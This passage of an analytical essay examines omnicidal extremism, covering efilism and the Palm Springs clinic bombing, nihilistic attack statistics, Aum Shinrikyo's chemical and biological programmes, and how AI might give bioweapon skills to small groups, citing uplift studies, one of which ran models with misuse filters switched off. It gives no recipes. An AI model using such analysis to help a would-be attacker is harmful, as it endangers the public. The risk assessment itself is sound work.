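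*Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) distinguishes three beliefs that news reports tended to mix together. Antinatalists think it wrong to have children, because each new life adds to the world's suffering. Pro-mortalists think it better to cease to exist, but oppose harming others. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, think that exterminating all conscious organisms would be good. The bomber used the terms for pro-mortalism and efilism interchangeably, but the hope in his manifesto of "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life" was efilist (quoted in The New Republic, *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing*). The website connected with the attack also cited negative utilitarianism, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

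So the world-exploder is no longer only a philosopher's example, and Kallenborn and Ackerman's 2023 remark is out of date. The bomber seems to have met both of Torres's conditions, wanting to die and wanting everyone else gone, which no notable group had combined when Torres wrote in 2016. But he did not try to end humanity. He said he attacked to get people's attention, and in his manifesto the sterilizing was to begin only after efilists had won the argument. It is also hard to know how much efilism motivated the attack. He had long had suicidal thoughts, and he wrote that the recent death of his closest friend had pushed him over the edge.

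He may not have been alone. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, with shipping him chemicals for explosives, and said that Park had stayed at his home for two weeks early in 2025. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the two had met in online antinatalist forums. Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports that Park died in custody, so the charge never went to trial. If it was true, two people with one of the rarest creeds found each other without either having to move. Most efilists have attacked nobody. Their main forum on Reddit had rules against violent speech, although some of the movement's best-known voices excused violence or called for it, and Reddit closed the forum after the bombing.

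### Attacks that officials call nihilistic

American prosecutors now class attacks like this one as nihilistic violent extremism, which they define as crime committed for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society at large and a desire to make it collapse through chaos. The Washington Post examined 17 attacks between July 2024 and December 2025 whose perpetrators left written explanations. At least six fitted the pattern, according to Al Jazeera's summary (2026). In one, a 15-year-old girl in Madison, Wisconsin, killed a teacher and a student at her school and left a statement titled "War against humanity", in which she called people filth. In another case, a 24-year-old man planned to attack Nashville's power grid with a drone, hoping to hasten the end of the interconnected world.

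Officials use the label for attacks with very different goals. Sorting the cases so far by Torres's four goals gives a more useful picture:

| Who | Reason | Goal | Furthest step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentti Linkola | Other species | Mass killing | A public remark |
| Nashville plotter | Hatred of modern society | End of civilization | A plan to attack a power grid |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Renewal of the world | A final war | Nerve gas in the Tokyo subway |
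| RISE | Other species, and renewal | Death of nearly everyone | A plan to poison a city's water |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Other species | Extinction | A manifesto |
| Palm Springs bomber | Suffering | End of all life | A car bomb at one clinic |

Nihilistic attacks are becoming more frequent. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), by the extremism research group PERIL, counts 210 plots and attacks in 33 countries since 2014: eight in 2023, 24 in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 69 in 2026 up to mid-November. Police or others stopped about half. The 108 that went ahead killed 228 people, an average of about two per attack. Some of the rise may come from closer attention by police and journalists, since PERIL relies on what they disclose.

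Few of these attackers seem to have wanted the end of humanity. The targets in 146 of the 210 cases were schools, and 88 perpetrators cited Columbine. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) connects two-thirds of a slightly larger set of incidents to online communities that celebrate mass killers or trade footage of real deaths. Beck's *The Church Bells Still Ring* (2026) describes how the attacker who killed two children and wounded 29 people at a Minneapolis church in August 2025 also idolized earlier killers. In PERIL's view, most such people want personal meaning, gratification and notoriety. Killers who want fame need other people to survive, so the button test would probably screen out many of them, though they might still use a weapon that destroyed a city.

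PERIL's count gives a rough idea of how rare such people are. About 130 million people are born each year. If 69 plots a year became the permanent rate, with one perpetrator each, about one person in two million would plan or carry out such an attack at some point in life. At the 2023 rate, the figure would be one in 16 million. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction. PERIL's figures are lower, but not absurdly so, especially since they leave out jihadists and other killers with conventional causes, as well as anyone who didn't get as far as a crime that somebody noticed. However, nobody knows how many of the people who shoot up a school would also destroy a city.

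The FBI's deputy director told Congress in November 2026 that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic extremism, about 85 per cent more than a year earlier. These are investigations, as the news agency IANS (2026) notes, and many concern networks that blackmail children into harming themselves. Definitions also differ too much to compare such totals safely. Europol, the EU's police agency, acknowledges that EU member states have no agreed definition, and some analysts deny that nihilistic extremism is a distinct phenomenon.

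### How many sects turn to mass killing

New religious movements are a closer model for self-governing communities than individuals are, because they have founders, doctrines, property and sometimes land of their own. Nobody keeps a complete register of them, but there are certainly thousands, and only a few are known for mass death. More than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana. In Uganda in 2000, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people, by Torres's figure, after a prophecy of the end failed. In both cases, as in Heaven's Gate, nearly all the dead were the movement's own followers. Among the best-known cases, only Aum tried to bring about the end of the world for everyone else.

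Estimating a rate requires a guess at how many such movements have existed. If there were 10,000 over the past half-century, each lasting 20 years on average, that makes 200,000 movement-years. One attempt in that time gives an annual chance of 1 in 200,000 per movement. At that rate, 10,000 communities with the same inclination would produce an attempt about every 20 years, compared with every year at the 1 in 10,000 used earlier. Counting RISE and the Arkansas group as attempts would shorten the interval to about seven years.

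These waiting times are uncertain. They rest on one event, so the usual statistical range for the true rate runs from about 40 times lower than the estimate to about six times higher, or from one attempt in 800 years to one in three and a half. The number of movements is also a guess. Sects are an imperfect stand-in for free communities, because they live under states that can tax, inspect and raid them, and very few have had the scientists or the money to attempt what Aum did. A community with capable AI and no government above it would be less constrained, so the historical rate may be too low.

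Counting attempts with unconventional weapons doesn't solve the problem, because the attackers had very different goals. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a town in Oregon with its own police force, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. No sect of the period came closer to being a self-governing community with a biological weapon. Its leaders wanted to win a county election by keeping other voters at home.

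People who want to end humanity may also become more common. Torres, drawing on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, expects apocalyptic movements to multiply when people feel their identity is threatened, cannot bear to lose it and see no ordinary way out. Torres argues that climate change and species loss will put more people in that position, and that some of them may see these changes as fulfilled prophecy.

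### What surveys can show

Surveys seem to find a wish for destruction almost everywhere. Researchers measure the "need for chaos" by asking people how far they agree that, for example, society should be burned to the ground. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15 per cent of Americans, or some 40 million adults, desire chaos, and links the desire to a feeling of losing status.

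Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, looked more closely at what such people want. They analysed large representative surveys from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, grouping respondents by their patterns of answers. About 20 per cent of respondents had a high need for chaos. Some wanted to tear society down and rebuild it, while others enjoyed destruction for its own sake. The researchers told PsyPost (2022) that a considerable fraction of those with a high need for chaos imagined rebuilding institutions without violence.

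Even the number of people who say they like destruction for its own sake does not measure the residual, because agreeing with a survey statement requires no action. PERIL recorded 16 nihilistic plots and attacks in the United States in the first ten and a half months of 2026, about one for every 2.5 million of the 40 million chaos-seekers. People's answers may also change. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* describes the need for chaos as a destructive mindset that arises when certain personalities meet certain circumstances, rather than a stable trait, so someone who wants to destroy everything after losing a job may feel differently a few months later.

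Surveys are also the wrong way to measure a very rare trait. Suppose one person in a million really would destroy civilization, and one respondent in a hundred picks the most extreme answer as a joke, by mistake or out of boredom. A sample of 5,000 people would include about 50 who picked it insincerely, and would have only a 1 in 200 chance of including even one person who meant it. That person would also have good reason to lie. If the true share were one in a billion, the survey would still produce about 50 alarming answers.

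## How did Aum Shinrikyo come to attempt mass killing, and why did it fall short?

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a yoga group in Tokyo, not as a gathering of people who wanted to kill. It formed around Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind 29-year-old acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. According to *Aum Alone in Japan* (Kisala, 1995), the group took the name Aum Shinrikyo, or Aum Supreme Truth, in July 1987, and Tokyo's government recognized it as a religious corporation in August 1989.

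Membership in Japan grew from about 4,000 in 1989 to about 10,000 in 1995, and the group had offices in Germany, Russia and the United States. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes recruits who felt stifled by a lack of purpose and spirituality. Some were scientists, engineers or doctors. Members donated heavily, and the group also ran restaurants and sold computers. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one leader put the group's net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. The later sale of its assets raised ¥1.5 billion for victims, about a hundredth of that sum, so either the leader exaggerated or most of the money disappeared.

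By 1985 Asahara was predicting an apocalypse, and at first he taught that he and his followers could avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. The belief that outsiders were going to die anyway probably made this last step easier to accept, because killing them early seemed to take little from them.

### Crimes that made leaving harder

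In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual exercise. Asahara feared attention from the authorities and ordered others to burn the body and dispose of the remains in secret. When the dead man's best friend became disillusioned and tried to leave early the next year, members killed him. In November 1989 they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of members, along with his wife and baby son.

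The drowning was an accident, but once Aum had concealed it, anyone who left could expose the group. Aum gained its legal status as a religion between the first murder and the Sakamoto killings. Mullins, in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, cites the legal writer Torii, who argues that Asahara and his closest associates used violence to hide information that would have led Aum to lose this status.

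About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle, roughly one in 800 of the group's Japanese members, carried out the killings and the later attacks. Bleek thinks that each crime lowered their inhibitions about the next, and that their guilt made it hard for them to consider leaving. Ordinary members helped, for example by working in the weapons facilities, but often didn't know what they were helping with. Prosecutors eventually indicted 192 people for the group's crimes, about 2 per cent of its Japanese membership.

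Kallenborn and Ackerman expect a plot to be difficult because its members must already share a rare motive. Asahara had thousands of followers who had joined for other reasons, and he led a few of them to mass murder through a series of smaller crimes, so he didn't need to find a dozen people who were already willing to commit it. Even so, he could not count on all of them. Olson reports that in March 1995 one member who was supposed to help release a toxin in a subway station decided not to load the devices.

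### An election, then weapons

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for the lower house of Japan's parliament. Aum spent millions of dollars on the campaign, and all 25 lost with very few votes. Bleek argues that this defeat turned Aum from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. But the defeat can't be the whole explanation, because the group had killed four people before the election, and Asahara had asked his disciples to name the most potent poison while he was planning Sakamoto's murder.

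That spring, members drove around the Tokyo area spreading what they believed was a bacterial toxin. They targeted parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. In the autumn, police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities.

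They started again in 1992. Bleek finds no outside event that explains the timing and attributes it to Asahara's whims. Some of the group's projects were fantasies. Members went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on machines that could cause earthquakes, and they took an interest in giant space mirrors that would reflect the sun's rays. Aum also bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for a bomb. In the summer of 1993, members released anthrax bacteria from the roof of Aum's building in Kameido, a district in eastern Tokyo. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues later surveyed 39 medical facilities that served the area, and none reported a case of anthrax (*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, 2004).

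Members testified that they had expected the epidemic to start a world war, after which Asahara would rule the world. This supports part of Thorstad's denial that Aum sought to destroy humanity, because Asahara would have needed people to rule. But he also taught that only his followers would survive the war, so the plan was still omnicidal. The plan also shows that people who seek mass destruction may not think they need a weapon that can kill billions, since Aum's leaders expected governments to do most of the killing.

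### The sarin attacks

Aum worked on both chemical and biological weapons, and relied on the chemical ones when the biological ones failed. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. Three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum lived there. The judges survived, but seven other people died at the time and an eighth died in 2008.

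During the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains converging on Kasumigaseki, the station that serves the National Police Agency and most major ministries. Police had been planning to raid Aum's premises two days later. Olson argues that the attackers wanted to kill as many police officers as possible before the raid, and considers the attack logical within the group's own values. So in its two deadliest attacks, Aum used weapons it had made for the apocalypse against a court and a police force that threatened it, and neither attack was itself an attempt to end the world.

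Sources disagree about the death toll because some victims died much later. Early accounts give 12 dead. According to The Japan Times (2020), 13 people had died by the end of 1996, and the fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died on 10 March 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage. The number of injured depends on who counts as a victim. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives more than 5,800, the number of people compensated under a relief law, while Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives more than 6,000.

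The two attacks killed 22 people. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) argues that with a little more time or luck Aum could have killed tens of thousands. The group had built a plant to make sarin on close to a military scale, but an accident put the plant out of use the summer before the subway attack. Killing tens of thousands would have been one of the worst crimes in history, but the toll would still have been far below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. That threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths, more than 50 million times the toll of the two attacks.

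### Why the biological programme failed

Aum spent years and millions of dollars trying to cause a contagious or easily spread disease, which might have killed far more people than sarin. The best evidence about that effort comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, thinks Aum most likely never obtained an organism that could do much harm. If it had, it would probably still have struggled to grow the organism, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively.

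Much of this looks like bungling. The head of the programme had studied viruses, not bacteria, and CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that much of the failure was attributed, at the study's launch, to a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The group released its supposed toxin even though mice exposed to it had stayed healthy, as had a man who nearly drowned in a tank of it. Asahara concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

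Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that mass killing with biological weapons must be far harder than many people claim, since a group with so much money, motivation and dedicated staff could not do it. He adds that cults may be especially bad at it because a paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere doesn't produce sound scientific judgement. If he is right, the people most willing to cause mass death are often among the least able to, which would leave fewer groups with both the motive and the means.

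That reassurance is limited, since the same paranoid organization made a working nerve agent, sarin. Danzig explains the difference by saying that a suitably trained person can get a long way in chemistry by following instructions, whereas work with bacteria takes hands-on skill that comes with practice. If he is right, the atmosphere inside the cult still allowed technical success in chemistry but made it unlikely in biology, which left less room for error.

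It is also hard to separate bungling from inherent difficulty, because a task with many steps magnifies differences in competence. Suppose a plot has to pass four independent hurdles. A group with a one in four chance at each hurdle succeeds about 0.4 per cent of the time, while a group with a three in four chance succeeds about 32 per cent of the time. The second group is three times as likely to pass each hurdle but 81 times as likely to succeed overall. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can infer little from Aum's failure about a more careful group, even if every hurdle Aum faced was real. The next section considers whether AI systems could make up for the skills Aum lacked.

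Aum's leaders kept trying despite repeated failures between 1990 and 1995, and their persistence is also a warning. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one is loaded.

### What the police missed

The group gave officials several chances to find out what it was doing:

| Date | What officials knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Someone had left an Aum badge in the missing Sakamoto family's home | Made no arrests, for lack of evidence |
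| July 1993 | Residents of Kameido made 118 complaints in one day about a stench from Aum's building | Took a sample of fluid and put it in a refrigerator |
| August 1994 | The casualties in Matsumoto included a judge in a case about Aum, and an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals that could make sarin | Continued the investigation |
| 16 November 1994 | Soil from near an Aum site contained traces of sarin | Drew up a plan to search Aum's facilities within months |
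| 15 December 1994 | The same | Judged a search premature |

Takahashi and colleagues report that Aum members refused to let health officials inspect the Kameido building. The officials saw no obvious risk apart from the smell, and after protests from neighbours Asahara agreed to leave the building. By the time the officials got inside two weeks later, the equipment was gone. The sample was not tested until after November 1999, when local authorities agreed to release it following long negotiations. It contained a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria. If it had been tested in 1993, police could have learned that a religious group was spraying anthrax bacteria over a residential neighbourhood 20 months before the subway attack.

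After the Matsumoto attack, the local police focused their suspicion on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had reported the gas. They did not formally apologize to him until 2002, according to *The Sentencing of Asahara*. Meanwhile, other police forces were collecting evidence against Aum. Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau, told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took the post in September 1993, "we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization".

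His later accounts explain the delay after November 1994. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) reports that senior officials spent an hour in December discussing the planned search and put it off because they did not fully understand the details. They also lacked enough evidence to arrest suspects in the two kidnapping cases that were to justify the search. A review of Kakimi's memoir, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, adds that police worried about sending officers into a sarin plant, and that the forces with jurisdiction were rural or suburban. Tokyo's police had the people and equipment for a large raid, but they had no Aum crime in Tokyo to investigate until the end of February 1995. Aum members then abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary's clerk whose sister had wanted to leave the group, and he died in captivity.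 Police then planned the raid for 22 March.

Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so somebody may have warned the group. Aum attacked because it expected a raid, and it might have done the same four months earlier if police had moved in November. But it would have had less time to prepare, and police had by then found strong evidence that it was making a nerve agent.

Japan's law on religion also played a part. The state had persecuted many religious groups before and during the Second World War, and it all but wiped out one, Omotokyo, by arresting its members, bulldozing its buildings and desecrating its founder's grave. In reaction, the Religious Corporations Law of 1951 allowed registered groups to own property and run businesses with tax advantages, on the assumption that religions serve the public good. Police could still investigate crimes such as murder, but VICE reports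 that they were reluctant to investigate religious groups at all, for fear of being accused of interfering with religious freedom. Aum therefore benefited mostly from official restraint, which is harder to fix by legislation than a legal immunity would be.

Villages had even fewer options. Residents of Namino, in southern Japan, fought Aum's attempt to set up a camp there, and in 1994 the village agreed to pay the group ¥920 million to leave. The payment solved the village's problem but gave Aum more money to spend elsewhere.

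CNAS calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but even the land-fraud arrests of 1990 made the leaders suspend their weapons work. Bleek concludes that a firm response to early, minor crimes may prevent worse ones, which fits a group whose crimes escalated in stages. The evidence is thin, though, because the arrests only delayed the programme.

### What became of the group

About 3,000 police officers raided 25 Aum facilities on 22 March 1995. By mid-May they had arrested Asahara and more than 200 of his followers. The courts stripped Aum of its status as a religious corporation later that year, and it went bankrupt in 1996. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 senior members in July 2018.

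The government did not ban the group. In January 1997 a commission unanimously refused to apply a Cold War law against subversion, citing "insufficient evidence of future danger". Mullins reports that critics suspected the security agency behind the request was looking for a new purpose after the Cold War. In December 1995 parliament had revised the Religious Corporations Law to require annual reports from religious bodies. Most of them objected, arguing that ordinary criminal law already covered violent groups, and some saw the revision as an attack on Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement that backed the opposition.

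Under a 1999 law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder, Aum's successors have had to report their members and assets every three months since 2000 and let inspectors into their buildings. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the Public Security Intelligence Agency asked for a ninth renewal of this surveillance, which otherwise ends on 31 January 2027. Inspectors had entered the groups' buildings 106 times since January 2024. The largest successor, Aleph, is also under a six-month order that forbids it to accept donations or use certain properties. The agency says Aleph and a smaller offshoot still openly revere Asahara. A third group, Hikari no Wa, says it has abandoned his teachings, but the agency considers that a pretence.

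The successor groups had about 1,650 followers in total in 2020. The Japan Times (2025) reports that more than 860 people joined in the decade to 2023, and that 52 per cent were in their twenties or younger. Many were therefore born after the subway attack. The groups have carried out no known mass attack, which could mean that they are harmless or that surveillance has worked. The agency that monitors them has an institutional interest in the second explanation, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

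### How much one case can establish

Aum first attempted mass poisoning about six years after its first yoga classes, and attacked the subway after 11 years. This one case shows that a peaceful community can turn omnicidal in about a decade, so a community's peaceful first years are weak evidence that it will stay peaceful.

Aum also shows that most members of such a community need not share its leaders' aim. An outsider who questioned a hundred Aum members at random in 1994 would have had only about a 12 per cent chance of reaching even one of the dozen insiders. A survey of a community's beliefs could therefore find only sincere meditators while a few leaders were preparing an attack.

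Aum's history cannot show how often groups turn to mass killing, or which groups to watch. People study Aum because it did, and they find a charismatic leader, a prophecy of doom, devoted followers and a closed compound. But many harmless religious groups have had some or all of these features, so anyone who had used them in 1987 to predict which groups would turn to mass killing would have suspected many innocent ones.

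It is also unclear how Aum would have developed without a state governing it. Police arrests interrupted its weapons work in 1990, and a police raid ended that work in 1995. A self-governing community would face neither unless outsiders were willing to intervene. But Aum killed people to escape a lawsuit, a police raid and perhaps the loss of its legal privileges, and a self-governing community would have fewer such reasons to attack. Aum was always subject to Japanese law, so we can't tell from its history which effect would be stronger.

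## What does AI change for small groups that want mass destruction?

Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and years of persistence, but it lacked the skills to make a working biological weapon. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that AI could soon give such skills to almost anyone. Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI system he warns about.

Amodei builds on a warning from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that new technologies would bring accidents and abuses within reach of individuals and small groups, without requiring large facilities or rare raw materials. Joy feared a "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Like Bostrom, Amodei thinks the danger comes from people who have both motive and ability. A disturbed loner, for example, can attack a school but probably can't release a plague.

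### Ability and motive

Amodei suspects that people able to cause mass destruction are less likely than average to want to. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality. That person has a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. There have been exceptions. Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician, carried on a bombing campaign against industrial society and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual, and that even these men could not have made or obtained a contagious weapon.

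He worries that AI will break the correlation by making a loner as capable as an expert. Renting a powerful AI, he writes, "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

His evidence for the correlation is a portrait of a typical expert and a few cases, and Aum did recruit scientists and doctors. But his argument doesn't need the correlation to be strong. Suppose that 30,000 experts could start a pandemic and that one in ten million of them would want to, a tenth of the rate that Bostrom finds plausible for people in general. The expected number of people both able and willing would then be 0.003. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million ordinary people who were willing at Bostrom's rate, the expected number would be 100, about 33,000 times as many. The larger pool accounts for a factor of about 3,300 of that increase, and the loss of the correlation for only a factor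 of ten.

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, one he has rarely heard, is that AI might be useful to a mass murderer in principle but real murderers never use it that way. Most of them are disturbed and unpredictable, and they lack the patience for a project that takes months. A disease may also infect the attacker, is hard to aim and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The record of nihilistic attackers supports the objection, since most of them chose schools and many were imitating earlier killers.

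Amodei calls the need for patience "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Aum's leaders persisted through five years of failure. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once the ability is widespread, but he sees a serious risk after millions of people have had it for a few years. The need for patience will also protect less if AI shortens the work from, say, a year to a weekend.

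What AI changes depends largely on why biological attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. David Manheim, who founded a research organization on long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it, since "they're busy". The historical record can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict few attacks as long as the means are scarce.

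### Long chains favour the powerful

Even a willing person with an expert adviser would have to complete many steps, and the number of steps affects who is dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater biological threat comes from a large number of poorly resourced people or a handful of powerful actors. They model an attack as a chain of independent steps. Power is distributed across actors by a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near one for the strongest.

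If an actor passes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, the chance of completing the chain is *p*^*n*. Suppose that a million weak actors try, each with a 10 per cent chance at every step, and that 100 powerful actors try, each with a 90 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show how the model behaves:

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, million weak actors | Expected successes, 100 powerful actors |
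|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 |

When an attack requires many steps, the likely attacker is powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely attackers.

AI could help weak actors by doing some of the steps for them. In the table, cutting the chain from six steps to four multiplies their successes by a hundred but barely changes those of powerful actors. AI could also improve weak actors' chances at each step. If a weak actor's chance at each step rose from 10 to 20 per cent, its chance of completing all six would be 64 times higher. A powerful actor that already succeeds at each step nine times out of ten has little room to improve, so the same help would reduce its advantage.

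These gains disappear if AI leaves one very hard step untouched. Suppose AI made five of the six steps certain, but weak actors still had a one in a million chance at the sixth. A million of them would still be expected to produce one success, the same as before. Sandberg and Nelson find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, claims to have found such a step. He argues that how a new organism spreads depends mostly on the world around it, so nobody can calculate the outcome from its design, and no AI could supply the missing data. He estimates that finding out how it would spread is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only well-resourced actors who mean to do harm could manage it. He presents this as a correction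 to Sandberg and Nelson, who he thinks attribute most of the danger to the many weak actors. In their model, weak actors pose most of the danger only when the chain of steps is short, so the two analyses agree more than he suggests. His multipliers are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply to new organisms. For known diseases, he relies on existing vaccines and quick action by health officials.

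Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes a similar case with simpler arithmetic. If a plot has seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, its overall chance is less than 1 per cent. She expects AI to help with research and planning, but much less with physical work. If it made three of the seven steps certain, the overall chance would rise to about 6 per cent. That would still discourage any one plotter, but about six in a hundred such plotters would succeed.

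The model suggests that if the chain stays long, an AI-empowered community with a destructive creed is a greater danger than a lone attacker. A community with its own laboratories, money and police is much nearer the powerful end of the scale than any individual. Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the model, and the former defence official Rebecca Hersman have since complained that discussion of AI and biology dwells on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

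### What the uplift studies found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Early evidence came from written tests. The American non-profit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of the best human virologists.

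A model's high score doesn't show that a novice could make use of the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biological experience problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some could use several leading AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. That comparison favours the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

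All of this happened on a screen, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the misuse filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. They had no human guidance apart from safety and AI training.

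Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who started. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

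Nine successes are too few to support firm conclusions. Using a statistical model chosen after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. If AI had made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent steps, success on all three would have been about 2.9 times as likely. The smaller gain is what one would expect if a single hard step decided most outcomes.

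Amodei says Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic was measuring different tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies sometimes had as few as eight to ten participants.

A better AI adviser could help novices much more in the laboratory if bad advice was what held them back in the trial, but it might not help much if they lacked hands-on skill. Joe Torres, who helped to run the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security News Wire reports that SecureBio and the research organization RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models, and found that wrong advice was frequent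 and that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, which give better answers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a researcher's reflections on running the trial, which began because models were beating experts on tests while their effects in the laboratory were unknown. That gap may have narrowed since, but no comparable trial has measured by how much.

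The trial also tested only novices. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the chance of passing a step rises most steeply for people of middling ability, so the same amount of help should benefit them most. A graduate student in a related science might gain much more than a novice. Amodei similarly wrote in January 2026 that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree through the whole process of making a biological weapon. A more cautious report from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that AI is replacing know-how that once took decades to acquire, and that physical obstacles are weakening but still matter.

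### Agents in place of recruits

When a plot needs several people, its organizers have to find others who share a very rare motive. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could reduce the number of people required.

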